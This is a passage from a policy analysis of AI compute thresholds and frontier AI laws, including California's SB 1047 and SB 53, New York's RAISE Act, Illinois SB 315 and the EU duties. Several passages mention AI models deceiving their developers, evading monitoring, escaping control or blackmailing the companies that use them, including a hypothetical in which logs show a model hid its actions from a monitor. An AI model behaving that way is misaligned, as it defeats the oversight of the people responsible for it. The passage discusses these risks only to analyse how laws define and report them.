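He also described the opposite outcome, in which companies find new ways to turn compute into capability and the incumbents stay ahead. The evidence from 2026 fits this outcome better, at least for the most capable models. In September, the three highest-scoring models that Epoch AI reported on its capabilities index came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone. A training run of 10^26 operations would have cost about $125 million at 2024 rental prices, so this would pay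 for about 80 such runs. Much of the money goes to inference and experiments, but the spending suggests that a company's total compute still separates the leaders from everyone else, even where the size of any one training run no longer does.

### Distillation raises the question of whose compute counts

Distillation gives a small "student" model some of the benefit of a large "teacher" model's compute-intensive training without repeating it. According to Ho, DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities with about 3 percent of the training compute.

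*Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, Harned's note for the law firm Fenwick, describes how a company could use distillation to avoid the EU Act's threshold. The company would train a teacher model with more than 10^25 operations but never market or use it in the EU. It would instead sell a student model in the EU that was trained below the threshold. Suppose the teacher took 5 × 10^25 operations and the student 3 percent of that, or 1.5 × 10^24. Under the Commission's guidelines, the developer must also count the computation that generated the student's training data, but not the teacher's own training. If the teacher were the size of Llama 3.1 405B and generated a trillion tokens, that would add about 8 × 10^23 operations, bringing the total to 2.3 × 10^24, less than a quarter of the threshold.

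Counting the teacher's training compute as well would cause the reverse problem. A small customer-service model trained on a few thousand answers from a frontier model would be assigned the teacher's total and all the duties that come with it. Many developers couldn't do the calculation anyway, because they train on answers from a rival's public service and don't know how the rival trained its model.

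Harned answers that the Act also lets regulators classify a model by benchmarks and other indicators, so it could still cover a capable student model. This is a good legal answer, but it relies on a capability trigger, which requires somebody to test the student first. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, still defend the threshold as a simple but imprecise way to select models for closer examination. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a later review, lists distillation, inference and low-compute fine-tuning among the unsolved problems of compute-based rules.

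ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, from December 2026, gives the best recent estimate of how much imitation helps. It puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind American ones and estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow so closely. Besides distillation, the estimate covers copying proven methods, training on the same specialised datasets and sometimes benefiting from stolen secrets. The follower's compute total includes none of the leader's effort.

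Hooker asks whether, in a system that combines several models, a threshold applies to each model or to their total compute. If it applies to each, a company can assemble a powerful system from exempt parts. Harned cites researchers who connected six open-weight models, each trained with less than 10^26 operations, and beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on one benchmark. If the threshold applies to the total, a chain of weak models could cross it without being dangerous.

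### Training across many sites makes the figure harder to check

A developer can also divide one training run among several data centres. The sites must keep exchanging updates to billions of parameters, and signal travel time between them slows the work. Ball expected progress in distributed training anyway because almost everyone stood to gain. Large companies could draw two gigawatts of power at each of five sites when no single place could supply ten. Universities could pool their small clusters, and Chinese developers could get more out of scarce chips.

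A developer that splits a training run of 10^26 operations across four sites still crosses the threshold, but the run is harder to detect. SB 1047 would have required data centres to identify customers who rented enough computing power to train a covered model, and the Commerce Department had proposed a similar rule. Each of the four sites would handle only 2.5 × 10^25 operations, so its operator might have no reason to identify the customer. Harned notes that the executive order's reporting duty for large clusters had the same gap because it applied to a single data centre. Hooker adds that a run may be impossible to trace when it is spread across machines whose many owners use privacy-protecting methods.

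Ball didn't know whether developers could train across data centres with different owners or different types of chip, and he thought it unlikely that frontier training would ever spread to millions of volunteers' computers. He worried about other actors hiding a run this way, but not much about OpenAI or another leading company doing so. Those other actors are also the least likely to be able to afford 10^26 operations, so this objection weakens the case for a law aimed at the largest companies less than the other objections do.

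Those companies pose a simpler verification problem. They usually keep their training compute secret from competitors. According to McCandlish, outsiders had generally overestimated Anthropic's, and the company did not need to scatter its runs for that to happen.

### A fixed threshold also catches more models every year

The last objection is about models above the threshold. Each year more developers can afford a training run of a given size, because chips get cheaper and companies spend more. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) tried to forecast how many models would exceed each threshold as a result. They projected the total compute that developers would use for training each year, divided it among models of different sizes according to past patterns, and counted the models above each threshold.

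By the end of 2028, they expect between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 operations, with a median of 165. For 10^26, they expect between 45 and 148, with a median of 81. They also expect the number of new models above each threshold to grow each year, so the regulator's workload would rise faster and faster.

They then tried a moving threshold, which covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date and brings in a steady 14 to 16 models a year. The figures for fixed thresholds are running totals, so the fair comparison is with the moving threshold's total for 2025 to 2028. That total is about 60 models, not far below the 81 for a fixed threshold of 10^26. But because the moving threshold's yearly number stays flat, a regulator could plan for about 15 new models a year. It would struggle to hire staff for the accelerating caseload that a fixed threshold would bring.

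Model counts also overstate the number of companies affected, since one developer may release several models a year, and it can reuse much of its compliance work across them. The forecast for 10^26 may also be too high. It assumes that developers will keep putting roughly the same proportions of their growing budgets into larger training runs, but OpenAI and Anthropic have both built leading models with smaller runs.

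### How a threshold can be too high and too low

As Heim and Koessler had noted, efficiency gains are a reason to lower the threshold, while the growing number of models above it is a reason to raise it. Both trends can be real because a compute threshold sorts models by the compute used to train them, while a regulator cares about what they can do. As the relationship between compute and capability changes, the threshold can wrongly exclude more models and wrongly include more. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* predicts that California's threshold will miss efficient new models while still covering older, inefficient ones.

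Whether the law should cover the extra models above the threshold depends on its purpose. If it exists because models beyond a certain ability can help someone make a biological weapon, it should cover all of them, because that ability remains dangerous when it becomes common. Better algorithms would then be a reason to lower the threshold, since models could reach that ability with less compute. But if the law exists to study the newest models, whose dangers nobody yet understands, it should no longer cover a model that matches the frontier of three years earlier, and the threshold should rise.

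A moving threshold serves only the second purpose. Suppose the largest training run today uses 10^26 operations and that this figure grows fourfold a year, the rate Heim and Koessler used, while algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year. In two years, the largest run will use 1.6 × 10^27 operations, and a threshold set at a tenth of that will be 1.6 × 10^26. Matching today's best model will take only 1.1 × 10^25. The moving threshold will exempt every model trained with an amount of compute between those last two figures, though each will be at least as capable as the model that justified the law. A fixed threshold of 10^26 would exempt somewhat fewer.

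### Repairing the threshold

The easiest fix is to change the number, which the EU Act requires the Commission to do when necessary. Under the Act, the threshold should "reflect the state of the art", but that standard doesn't specify which purpose the number should serve. California's Department of Technology recommends changes every year, but the legislature has to adopt them, and Reason Foundation isn't sure it will. Its article assumes that algorithmic efficiency doubles only every 16 months, half the rate Epoch AI estimates. Even at that rate, a capability that requires 10^26 operations today would require 10^25 in about four and a half years.

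Regulators can also count more carefully. Hooker complained in 2024 that no policy had rules for models with several stages of training or many sub-networks. The Commission's guidelines have since covered the stages, and counting the parameters active for each token already includes the training of every sub-network, as she wanted. Careful counting makes the figure fairer between developers, but it doesn't show whether a given number of operations now produces more capability than it did last year.

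Hooker prefers a threshold that adjusts itself, as some economic rules do. The EU sets its poverty line at 60 percent of median income, and one American threshold for consumer credit follows inflation every year. She argues that a fixed limit suits blood alcohol because human bodies don't change from year to year. For AI, she suggests examining the top 5 to 10 percent of each year's models and comparing biological models only with one another. But a developer can't know before training where its model will rank, since that depends on what its rivals release, so the threshold would lose the advance notice that made compute attractive. The number of models covered would also depend on which models enter the ranking, and developers publish thousands of small variants. Kumar and Manning's version avoids this second problem, but it still requires someone to know the size of the largest training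 run, which its developer may keep secret. A regulator would therefore have to collect the figures and announce a number in advance.

Her other proposal is to rank models by an index that counts compute as one of several measures. The index would include tests for the specific dangers that worry the government, and officials would have to name those dangers publicly. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy primer drawn from her essay, recommends much the same. Cohere develops models and would be subject to the rules, which is a reason to check its arguments but doesn't make them wrong.

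Heim and Koessler accept the need for other measures, and consider the argument over whether capability or compute makes the better threshold "misguided" because a law can use both. They are especially hopeful about effective compute, which would correct the drift directly by adjusting for better algorithms. But regulators can't calculate it without an agreed rate of algorithmic improvement. After two years, the same training run would count as 4 times its actual size at one end of Ho's interval and 2,500 times at the other. Regulators could hardly expect a company to accept legal duties that depend on which rate they choose.

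How much these objections matter depends on the duty attached to the threshold. Ball wanted compute thresholds dropped, but he thought they had been a reasonable way to get the four or so largest developers talking to the federal government about their safety plans. He objected to using them for lasting rules that impose real costs. Caputo's first recommendation was greater transparency, though he expected regulators to find it harder to achieve if many small companies reached the frontier.

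## September 2024 to mid-2025: from a vetoed bill to transparency duties

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting and that developers must adopt safety protocols. But he objected to the bill's compute and cost trigger, and wanted a framework based on a system's actual risks.

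Newsom gave two reasons, one for covering more models and one for covering fewer. The first was that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as large ones, so a law aimed only at large models could give the public a "false sense of security". The second was that the bill ignored how people would use a model. It applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model, whether or not the system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. Newsom asked for a measure of risk based on evidence about AI systems and their capabilities, but he didn't say what measure would address both concerns.

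### Would a rule about use have covered the same harms?

According to Gluck (2024), in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, SB 1047 was meant to prevent "critical harms", including cyberattacks and the creation of weapons of mass destruction. A rule about deployment could prevent some of these harms. For example, if a utility puts a model in charge of part of the power grid, a regulator can tell the utility what precautions to take.

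Other routes to the same harms involve no deployment that a regulator could supervise. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a pathogen is not a regulated organization and is probably committing a crime already. If thieves steal a model before its release, there is no deployment to regulate. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that once a developer has built an unsafe system, nobody can enforce restrictions on its users, let alone on the system itself.

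Dean Ball, the critic of compute thresholds, and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan raise another problem in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). During training, a model may acquire a tendency to deceive people, and its later users will have little ability to detect this. It makes little sense to give a company rules for using a model safely when the model might blackmail or defraud that company.

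Newsom's second reason therefore fits bias in hiring or lending much better than it fits the harms in SB 1047. A use-based law can also burden businesses heavily. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators seriously considered until March 2025. It would have required impact assessments and risk plans for AI systems that could materially affect a consumer's access to jobs, credit or other services. On their reading, a company that advertised a job on social media might have needed an assessment, because the platform's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. This is the widest reading of one bill, and they admit that a court might have rejected it as absurd. But use-based rules reach every business that adopts the technology, while SB 1047 would have affected only a few developers and the data centres that served them.

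### The evidence dilemma

Newsom asked three academics, Jennifer Tour Chayes, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Fei-Fei Li, to propose a better approach. Their working group published a draft in March 2025, received more than 60 responses, and released the final *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* on 17 June. The report takes no position on any bill.

The group begins with the "evidence dilemma", a term from an international scientific report by 96 experts. A government that acts early on thin evidence may adopt measures that turn out to be useless or unnecessary. If it waits for better evidence, a sudden jump in capabilities may leave society unprepared or with no time for a remedy. In 2025 there was already solid evidence that people used AI for scams and fake sexual images. The evidence on AI-assisted hacking, biological attacks and loss of human control was growing, but experts interpreted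 it very differently. Some expected society-wide harm within months, while others thought it was decades away.

The group recommends rules that produce evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) says more bluntly that the first goal of regulation "must be producing evidence". A government can require companies to document their work without first settling which risks are real. This approach handles the danger of acting too early well, since an unnecessary documentation duty wastes some staff time but does little other damage. It does less about the danger of acting too late, because if the pessimists are right about the timing, the harm may occur before regulators finish reviewing the documents.

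The best evidence available to the group came largely from the companies. OpenAI had written that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Google had reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the company's early-warning level for cyberattacks, and Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them. The companies published these reports voluntarily and could have stopped under commercial pressure. Anthropic later gave this risk as a reason to support legislation, warning that without a law, developers could face growing incentives to "dial back" their own safety programmes.

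### What "trust but verify" involves

The working group summed up its approach as "trust but verify": policymakers should draw on developers' knowledge, since developers know their technology best, but someone independent should check their claims.

The California Report on Frontier AI Policy based the second half of the motto "trust but verify" on the histories of tobacco and oil. By the 1950s, strong evidence linked smoking to lung cancer. Tobacco companies' private research confirmed the harm, while their public campaigns stressed uncertainty. The first American warning label, in 1966, said only that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". ExxonMobil's scientists projected global warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy while the company publicly called such projections speculative. Some commenters on the draft thought the comparison unfair because AI companies already publish a good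 deal about their risks, and the report says it doesn't attribute the same motives to them. The tobacco case is still instructive because the companies managed to confuse the public about the evidence even though independent studies were available. The report concludes that "transparency alone is insufficient".

It therefore recommends a combination of measures. Developers would publish information on how they acquire data, what safety and security practices they follow, how they test models before release, and how people use the models afterwards. In a 2024 transparency index, 14 major developers averaged 47 percent on risks, 31 percent on measures to reduce those risks, and 15 percent on the effects of their models after release.

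Outside researchers would test the models too. They are more numerous and varied than any company's staff, and have no commercial ties to the company. But many companies' terms of service forbid this kind of research, so a researcher who finds a flaw risks a ban or a lawsuit. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates called for a legal safe harbour for such work. The group also favours a safe harbour, along with protection for whistleblowers.

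Finally, developers would have to report adverse events to the government, and users could do so voluntarily. Reporting places little burden on a company unless something goes wrong, and it can alert regulators to harms that nobody predicted. But the group advises starting with a short, tightly defined list of reportable harms, because broad criteria in other fields have overwhelmed regulators with trivial reports. A short list will leave out some unpredicted harms, so the group recommends reviewing it often.

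Two weaknesses are harder to fix. Studies of adverse vaccine reactions suggest that many people fail to report even when the law requires it. Somebody also has to read the reports, which can be expensive. The US cybersecurity agency's programme for mandatory incident reports is estimated to cost several billion dollars over ten years.

### The argument for information duties

Supporters of transparency laws say regulators know too little to set technical standards. A regulator would need to know which tests predict real harm and which safeguards work, and in 2025 even developers disagreed about both. Anthropic argued that rigid government standards would be counterproductive because evaluation methods "become outdated within months", as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic proposes transparency policy framework* (2025).

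Developers hold the relevant information. They run the tests, see much of the misuse first, and write up both for internal use. The working group therefore thinks that requiring them to share this material would be a relatively small burden on them.

Once several companies have published, outsiders can compare them. If four test whether their models can help with biological weapons and a fifth doesn't, customers, journalists and legislators can ask why. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI* describes this as a way to reveal good practices and set a baseline, which lawmakers could later make compulsory. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* also suggests letting courts compare a defendant's documents with those of its peers.

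Publication also gives the law something to enforce. A company that quietly ignores its own voluntary policy may not have broken any AI law. Anthropic wanted the law to explicitly prohibit developers from lying about whether they comply with their frameworks. The bill that became SB 53, the California law Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto, prohibited materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, according to Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025). Consumers could also use a company's disclosures as evidence in claims over unfair or deceptive practices, according to the lawyer Lily Li in IAPP's *With SB 53, California puts AI disclosure requirements on the map*.

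Anthropic had an interest in the outcome. It already published a safety framework, so a law on this model would have changed little for it and required its competitors to publish one too. The argument is still sound within its limits, but such a law would penalize only dishonesty, so a company could comply by publishing a weak plan and following it.

### What disclosure leaves undone

Disclosure laws are meant to pressure companies through their customers, investors and reputations. Stanford Law School's *California’s Disclosure Gambit* (2026) questions whether this works for technology that could cause mass casualties. Financial disclosure didn't prevent the crash of 2008, environmental impact statements haven't stopped ecological damage, and nutrition labels haven't ended obesity. These examples don't show how much worse things would have been without disclosure, so they are weak evidence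 that it achieves nothing, but better evidence that it doesn't solve a serious problem by itself. Disclosure may do even less for frontier AI than for food, because a shopper who reads a label can buy something else, while the working group notes that individuals can't meaningfully opt out of AI's effects on society.

Industry complained of the opposite problem. Semafor's *How California’s AI safety proposal could pose more risks* reported OpenAI's warning to lawmakers during the SB 53 debate that they might create the "CEQA of AI innovation". CEQA, the California Environmental Quality Act of 1970, began as a seemingly simple check for environmental harm and led to long court battles over new construction. The comparison is weaker than it sounds because injured parties can't sue under SB 53 and must rely on the attorney general, as Stanford Law School notes. Still, a reporting duty can be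 both burdensome and useless. Reason Foundation worries about SB 53's quarterly risk summaries, which large developers must file even when nothing has changed.

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) made the most specific criticism in November 2025, when it argued against adopting SB 53 as the federal standard. The law provides no systematic way to check whether companies keep their commitments, so the attorney general has to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and suspicion. ARI therefore expects the state to act only in fairly egregious cases.

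The law also sets no minimum for the commitments. A company could announce that it does essentially nothing about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant. A company that had promised more could withdraw the promise by publishing a new policy. SB 53 also would not require a company to reduce a grave danger it discovered in a model already in use. In 2026, ARI said that each of the three leading developers had walked back or worked around its own safety commitments over the previous two years.

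The reply is that a minimum standard would have been premature, because nobody had agreed on what adequate testing looked like. A legislature that guessed in 2025 might have forced companies to keep running obsolete tests. Anthropic proposed flexible requirements that could tighten as good practices emerged. This argument is a stronger response to ARI's demand for standards than to its demand for verification, since an auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised even if nobody agrees on which tests are best. The working group had asked for independent checks in the same report that recommended disclosure. According to a California State Assembly analysis, a later California bill, SB 813, would have the state designate private organisations to carry out such checks.

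The case for waiting also depends on how fast the risks grow. By 2026, Anthropic had changed its position. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* says the company supported the state disclosure laws but that, given the pace of progress, transparency alone is "no longer sufficient".

### Which developers should owe these duties

The working group compared four bases for a threshold and advised legislators to start from the purpose of the law. A law meant to spare start-ups could use head count or revenue, for example, while one meant to prevent misuse could use tests of dangerous capabilities.

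| Basis | Example | Working group's view | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Number of employees | "Generally undesirable" | Misses small firms with powerful models and covers large firms that only experiment with AI |
| Cost | Training compute | "Should not be used alone" | Predicts risk poorly and may need very frequent updating |
| Model | Score on a hacking test | Promising | Nobody has settled which tests to trust |
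| Impact | Number of commercial users | Promising | Developers may not know how people use their models |

The group says that thresholds based on cost, such as training compute, "should not be used alone". If legislators use compute thresholds "at all", these may work best as an "initial filter to cheaply screen for entities that may warrant greater scrutiny". This position is close to Heim and Koessler's, though less favourable to compute thresholds. The group repeats the familiar objections about algorithmic efficiency, inference and distillation, and adds that compute doesn't measure how a developer distributes its model or how widely people adopt it. But it thinks compute may be the best of the cost measures, because spending and dataset size are hard to compare between developers.

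The group was more critical of using company size as a threshold. It cited DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, which had shown that a fairly small organisation could build a very influential model. Even OpenAI and Anthropic can look small if a regulator measures size by number of employees.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

Less than three weeks later, Ball and Ramakrishnan argued for an entity-based trigger. Their sample statute covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration, but they count just five to ten American firms at the frontier. Because the trigger measures AI spending, it would not cover a retailer with huge revenue and a small AI team, which avoids part of the working group's criticism.

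They expect the leading companies to change more slowly than the leading models, so legislators would have to revise the trigger less often. They compare AI with banking. A drug usually stays as safe as it was when it left the factory, so regulators can approve it as a product. A bank's failures can make a sound financial product risky overnight, so regulators supervise the bank itself. A model's safety also depends on its developer, which keeps changing the model and must defend it against new attacks.

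Some dangers also don't come from any single model. A spy might steal an algorithm, or an employee might sabotage a safety system. A developer might have one model that can act with great autonomy but has no secret information about biology, and a much weaker model that does have it. Neither would be especially dangerous alone, and a rule that applied to each model separately could miss the risk of using them together.

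An entity-based trigger also avoids some awkward definitions. If a law requires a report for every new model, someone must decide when an updated model counts as new. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead have the company report at regular intervals on any major new capability or dangerous tendency it has found, and report separately before especially risky decisions. No one would have to decide whether a small model's compute total includes the compute of a larger model used to design it.

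They also see a danger in making test results the trigger. If a company comes under the law by finding a dangerous capability, it has a reason not to test for one. With a spending trigger, it has the same duties whatever it finds.

A spending threshold still needs clear definitions. A company may use the same chips to train models and to serve customers, so its accountants have some discretion over what counts as research. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* reports a related worry that companies might arrange their operations to stay below SB 53's revenue threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and that with so few firms at the frontier, it would be obvious if one tried to split itself up. Their answer addresses shell companies better than creative accounting. They also accept that legislators may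 need to change the trigger as the industry develops.

The more serious objection is that a small firm can build a dangerous model. Newsom had made this point about small models, and the working group used DeepSeek as its example. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their approach may not be adequate if dangerous capabilities spread widely. They argue that it would still be necessary, because the largest developers would continue to produce risks that nobody had seen before. They admit that they have no "very good answer" for everything behind the frontier. If only a few smaller firms posed a particular danger, a second entity-based rule might cover them.

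*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) suggests another way to cover small firms, with one threshold for general capability and separate ones for particular kinds of risk. Crossing any of them would be enough to cover a developer. The law could then apply to a small company with a dangerous biological model however little it spent, if somebody had tested the model. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that even strict limits on possessing such models would work once the models became common, unless countries cooperated closely, and they worry about the effect on personal liberty. They would prefer heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure, partly by using frontier models.

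## September 2025 to July 2026: laws that use compute to trigger transparency and incident reporting

SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, draws on both compute thresholds and Ball and Ramakrishnan's idea of regulating the companies that spend the most on AI. The California law covers models trained with more than a set amount of compute, and places heavier duties on their developers if their revenue is also above a threshold. Almost all of those heavier duties require developers to publish or report something. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) called this a "very light-touch approach", much narrower than SB 1047.

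New York and Illinois then adopted most of California's wording. The European Union's duties for models with systemic risk also start from a compute threshold, but they require much more than disclosure.

### How California's text spread

The original version of New York's RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing to train, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The final version of SB 1047 used the same trigger. The New York bill would also have barred a developer from releasing a model that it judged to create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* describes as 100 serious injuries or a billion dollars in damage.

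Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, but only after legislators agreed to rewrite it. In her memorandum, she complained of "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had opened negotiations with a nearly verbatim copy of SB 53, and legislators negotiated the return of some stronger provisions, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). She signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, as the law firm Wiley reports in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendments removed the cost condition and the ban on risky releases but kept the 72-hour deadline for incident reports.

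The rewrite also shortened the list of reportable incidents. The earlier version included theft or escape of a model's weights, critical failures of technical controls, and unauthorized use of a model, according to the National Law Review. Under the amended version, theft of weights is reportable in its own right only when it results in death or bodily injury, so a developer might not have to tell New York that a foreign intelligence service had copied its frontier model if no one was hurt.

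Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as following one template. Illinois's main addition is a yearly independent audit, which no other state requires (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

The table compares the wording in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, which reproduces the EU duties. The EU column also draws on the Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with Article 55.

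| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 | EU systemic-risk duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Model trained with more than 10^26 operations | Same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Same as California | Presumed above 10^25; the Commission can designate others |
| Revenue test | Heavier duties above $500 million in the previous year, including affiliates | Same | Same | None |
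| Safety framework | Large developers publish one and follow it | Same, with a description "in detail" | Same, from 2028 | Signatories of the Code write one |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers, for each new frontier model; large ones add risk summaries | Same | Same, with machine-readable summaries | Article 55 requires no public report |
| Reportable incident | Death or injury from stolen or altered weights or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception of the developer | Same | Same | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, or disruption of critical infrastructure |
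| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Same as New York | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code |
| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly, from 2028 | None in Article 55 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
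| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025; Commission enforcement from 2 August 2026 |

### What the framework and the report contain

All three state laws concern catastrophic risk, which they define in almost identical words. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human supervision.

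A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must address ten subjects, including how the company decides that a model's capabilities could be catastrophic, what it does in response, how it protects unreleased weights, and how it manages the risks of models its own staff use. New York's law requires a developer to describe how it "handles" each subject and California's requires it to describe how it "approaches" each one, but both let the company decide what those answers are. A company that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. The main legal change is that a large developer can now face a civil penalty for breaking its own framework.

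The transparency report is due when a developer deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. A smaller frontier developer's report must give the company's website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. It need not mention safety testing. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. Either can put all this in a system card, the technical document that many companies already publish with a new model.

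Developers don't have to publish a report on a model they use only internally, but large developers must send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. California lets the company choose another reasonable schedule, whereas New York must agree to the change. New York and Illinois also require large developers to file a disclosure statement naming their major owners and a contact person, and to pay a share of the cost of administering the law. New York's office can add reporting requirements by regulation, without a new statute.

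### How the incident deadlines work

Frontier developers of every size must report critical safety incidents, but few events qualify. Stolen weights and loss of control count only if they cause death or bodily injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk counts only once it has happened. The only kind of event a developer must report before anyone is hurt is a model deceiving the developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

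The reporting deadlines differ in length and in when they start. Suppose that in March 2027, when all three state laws are in force, engineers find logs suggesting that a model hid its actions from a monitoring system. On 4 March they have enough facts to reasonably believe that a critical safety incident occurred, and on 10 March an internal investigation confirms it. Illinois requires a report within 72 hours of the reasonable belief, so the report is due on 7 March. New York's law uses the same starting point but also mentions 72 hours from a determination that an incident has occurred, so a developer might be able to argue that the report is due on 13 March.

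California's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident, but SB 53 doesn't define discovery. California's report is due on 19 March if discovery means the reasonable belief and on 25 March if it means the confirmation. Illinois could therefore receive its report 18 days before California does.

If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, all three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours. The developer sends the urgent report to an authority suited to the emergency, such as the police, which may not be the agency that collects ordinary reports (in California, the Office of Emergency Services).

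In the EU, the Code gives signatories 2 days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and 15 days to report a violation of fundamental rights or serious harm to health, property or the environment, according to ALLAI (2025), a Dutch AI policy organisation. They must then send updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that, according to a summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025). Signatories may have to report a single serious injury even if there is no sign of a risk to 50 people.

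The EU definition has a different weakness. It was written for AI systems, meaning products built on models, and appears to treat property as physical objects, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. If a model breaks into a software company and damages nothing physical, the developer may owe no report unless the attack also disrupts critical infrastructure or causes another listed harm. The European Commission recognises this mismatch in its guidelines and tries to include cybersecurity incidents. Developers may also hesitate to report doubtful cases for fear of incriminating themselves. The Commission says a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* says it is unclear whether this principle will hold in practice.

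Article 55 also requires developers to conduct adversarial testing, mitigate systemic risks, and provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. SB 53 requires large developers to describe their approach to similar subjects and then follow it. A regulator can therefore object to a weak plan under the EU rule, while California's attorney general can object when a developer doesn't do what it said it would.

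### What an Illinois auditor will check

From 2028, a large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year. A company that qualifies as large later gets 90 days before the duty begins. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from transparency to verification.

The auditor must have access to experts in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The developer must show the auditor all the materials the audit reasonably requires, including unredacted versions of what the developer published. The developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises without taking copies, and may restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted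 copy.

In the report, the auditor must state whether the developer "substantially complied" with the act's section on frameworks and transparency reports, explain any material deviation, and assess the developer's internal controls. This answers half of ARI's criticism of SB 53, since somebody other than the attorney general will check whether a developer keeps its commitments. It leaves the other half unanswered, because a developer that promised very little can pass. Incident reporting is in a different section of the act, so the auditor doesn't have to establish whether the developer reported every incident it should have, but can still check whether it followed its own framework's procedures for identifying incidents.

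### Three developers under SB 53

SB 53 applies some duties to a company and others to a particular model. A company is a large frontier developer if its revenue is high enough and it has trained, or started to train, at least one frontier model. Such a company must have a framework and an anonymous channel for employees' concerns. Whether a company must publish a transparency report depends on the model it is about to deploy, and whether it must report an incident depends on the model involved.

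Alder has $20 billion in annual revenue and a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations. Birch has $50 million in revenue and a model trained with 2 × 10^26. Cedar also has $20 billion in revenue. It trained an old model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations and has now trained a stronger one from scratch with 8 × 10^25.

| Duty | Alder's model | Birch's model | Cedar's new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow a published safety framework | Yes | No | No; the framework need only cover the old model |
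| Publish a basic transparency report | Yes | Yes | No |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments | Yes | No | No |
| Send the state summaries on internal use | Yes | No | No |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes | Encouraged, not required |
| Civil penalty for failing to do these things | Up to $1 million per violation | None | None |

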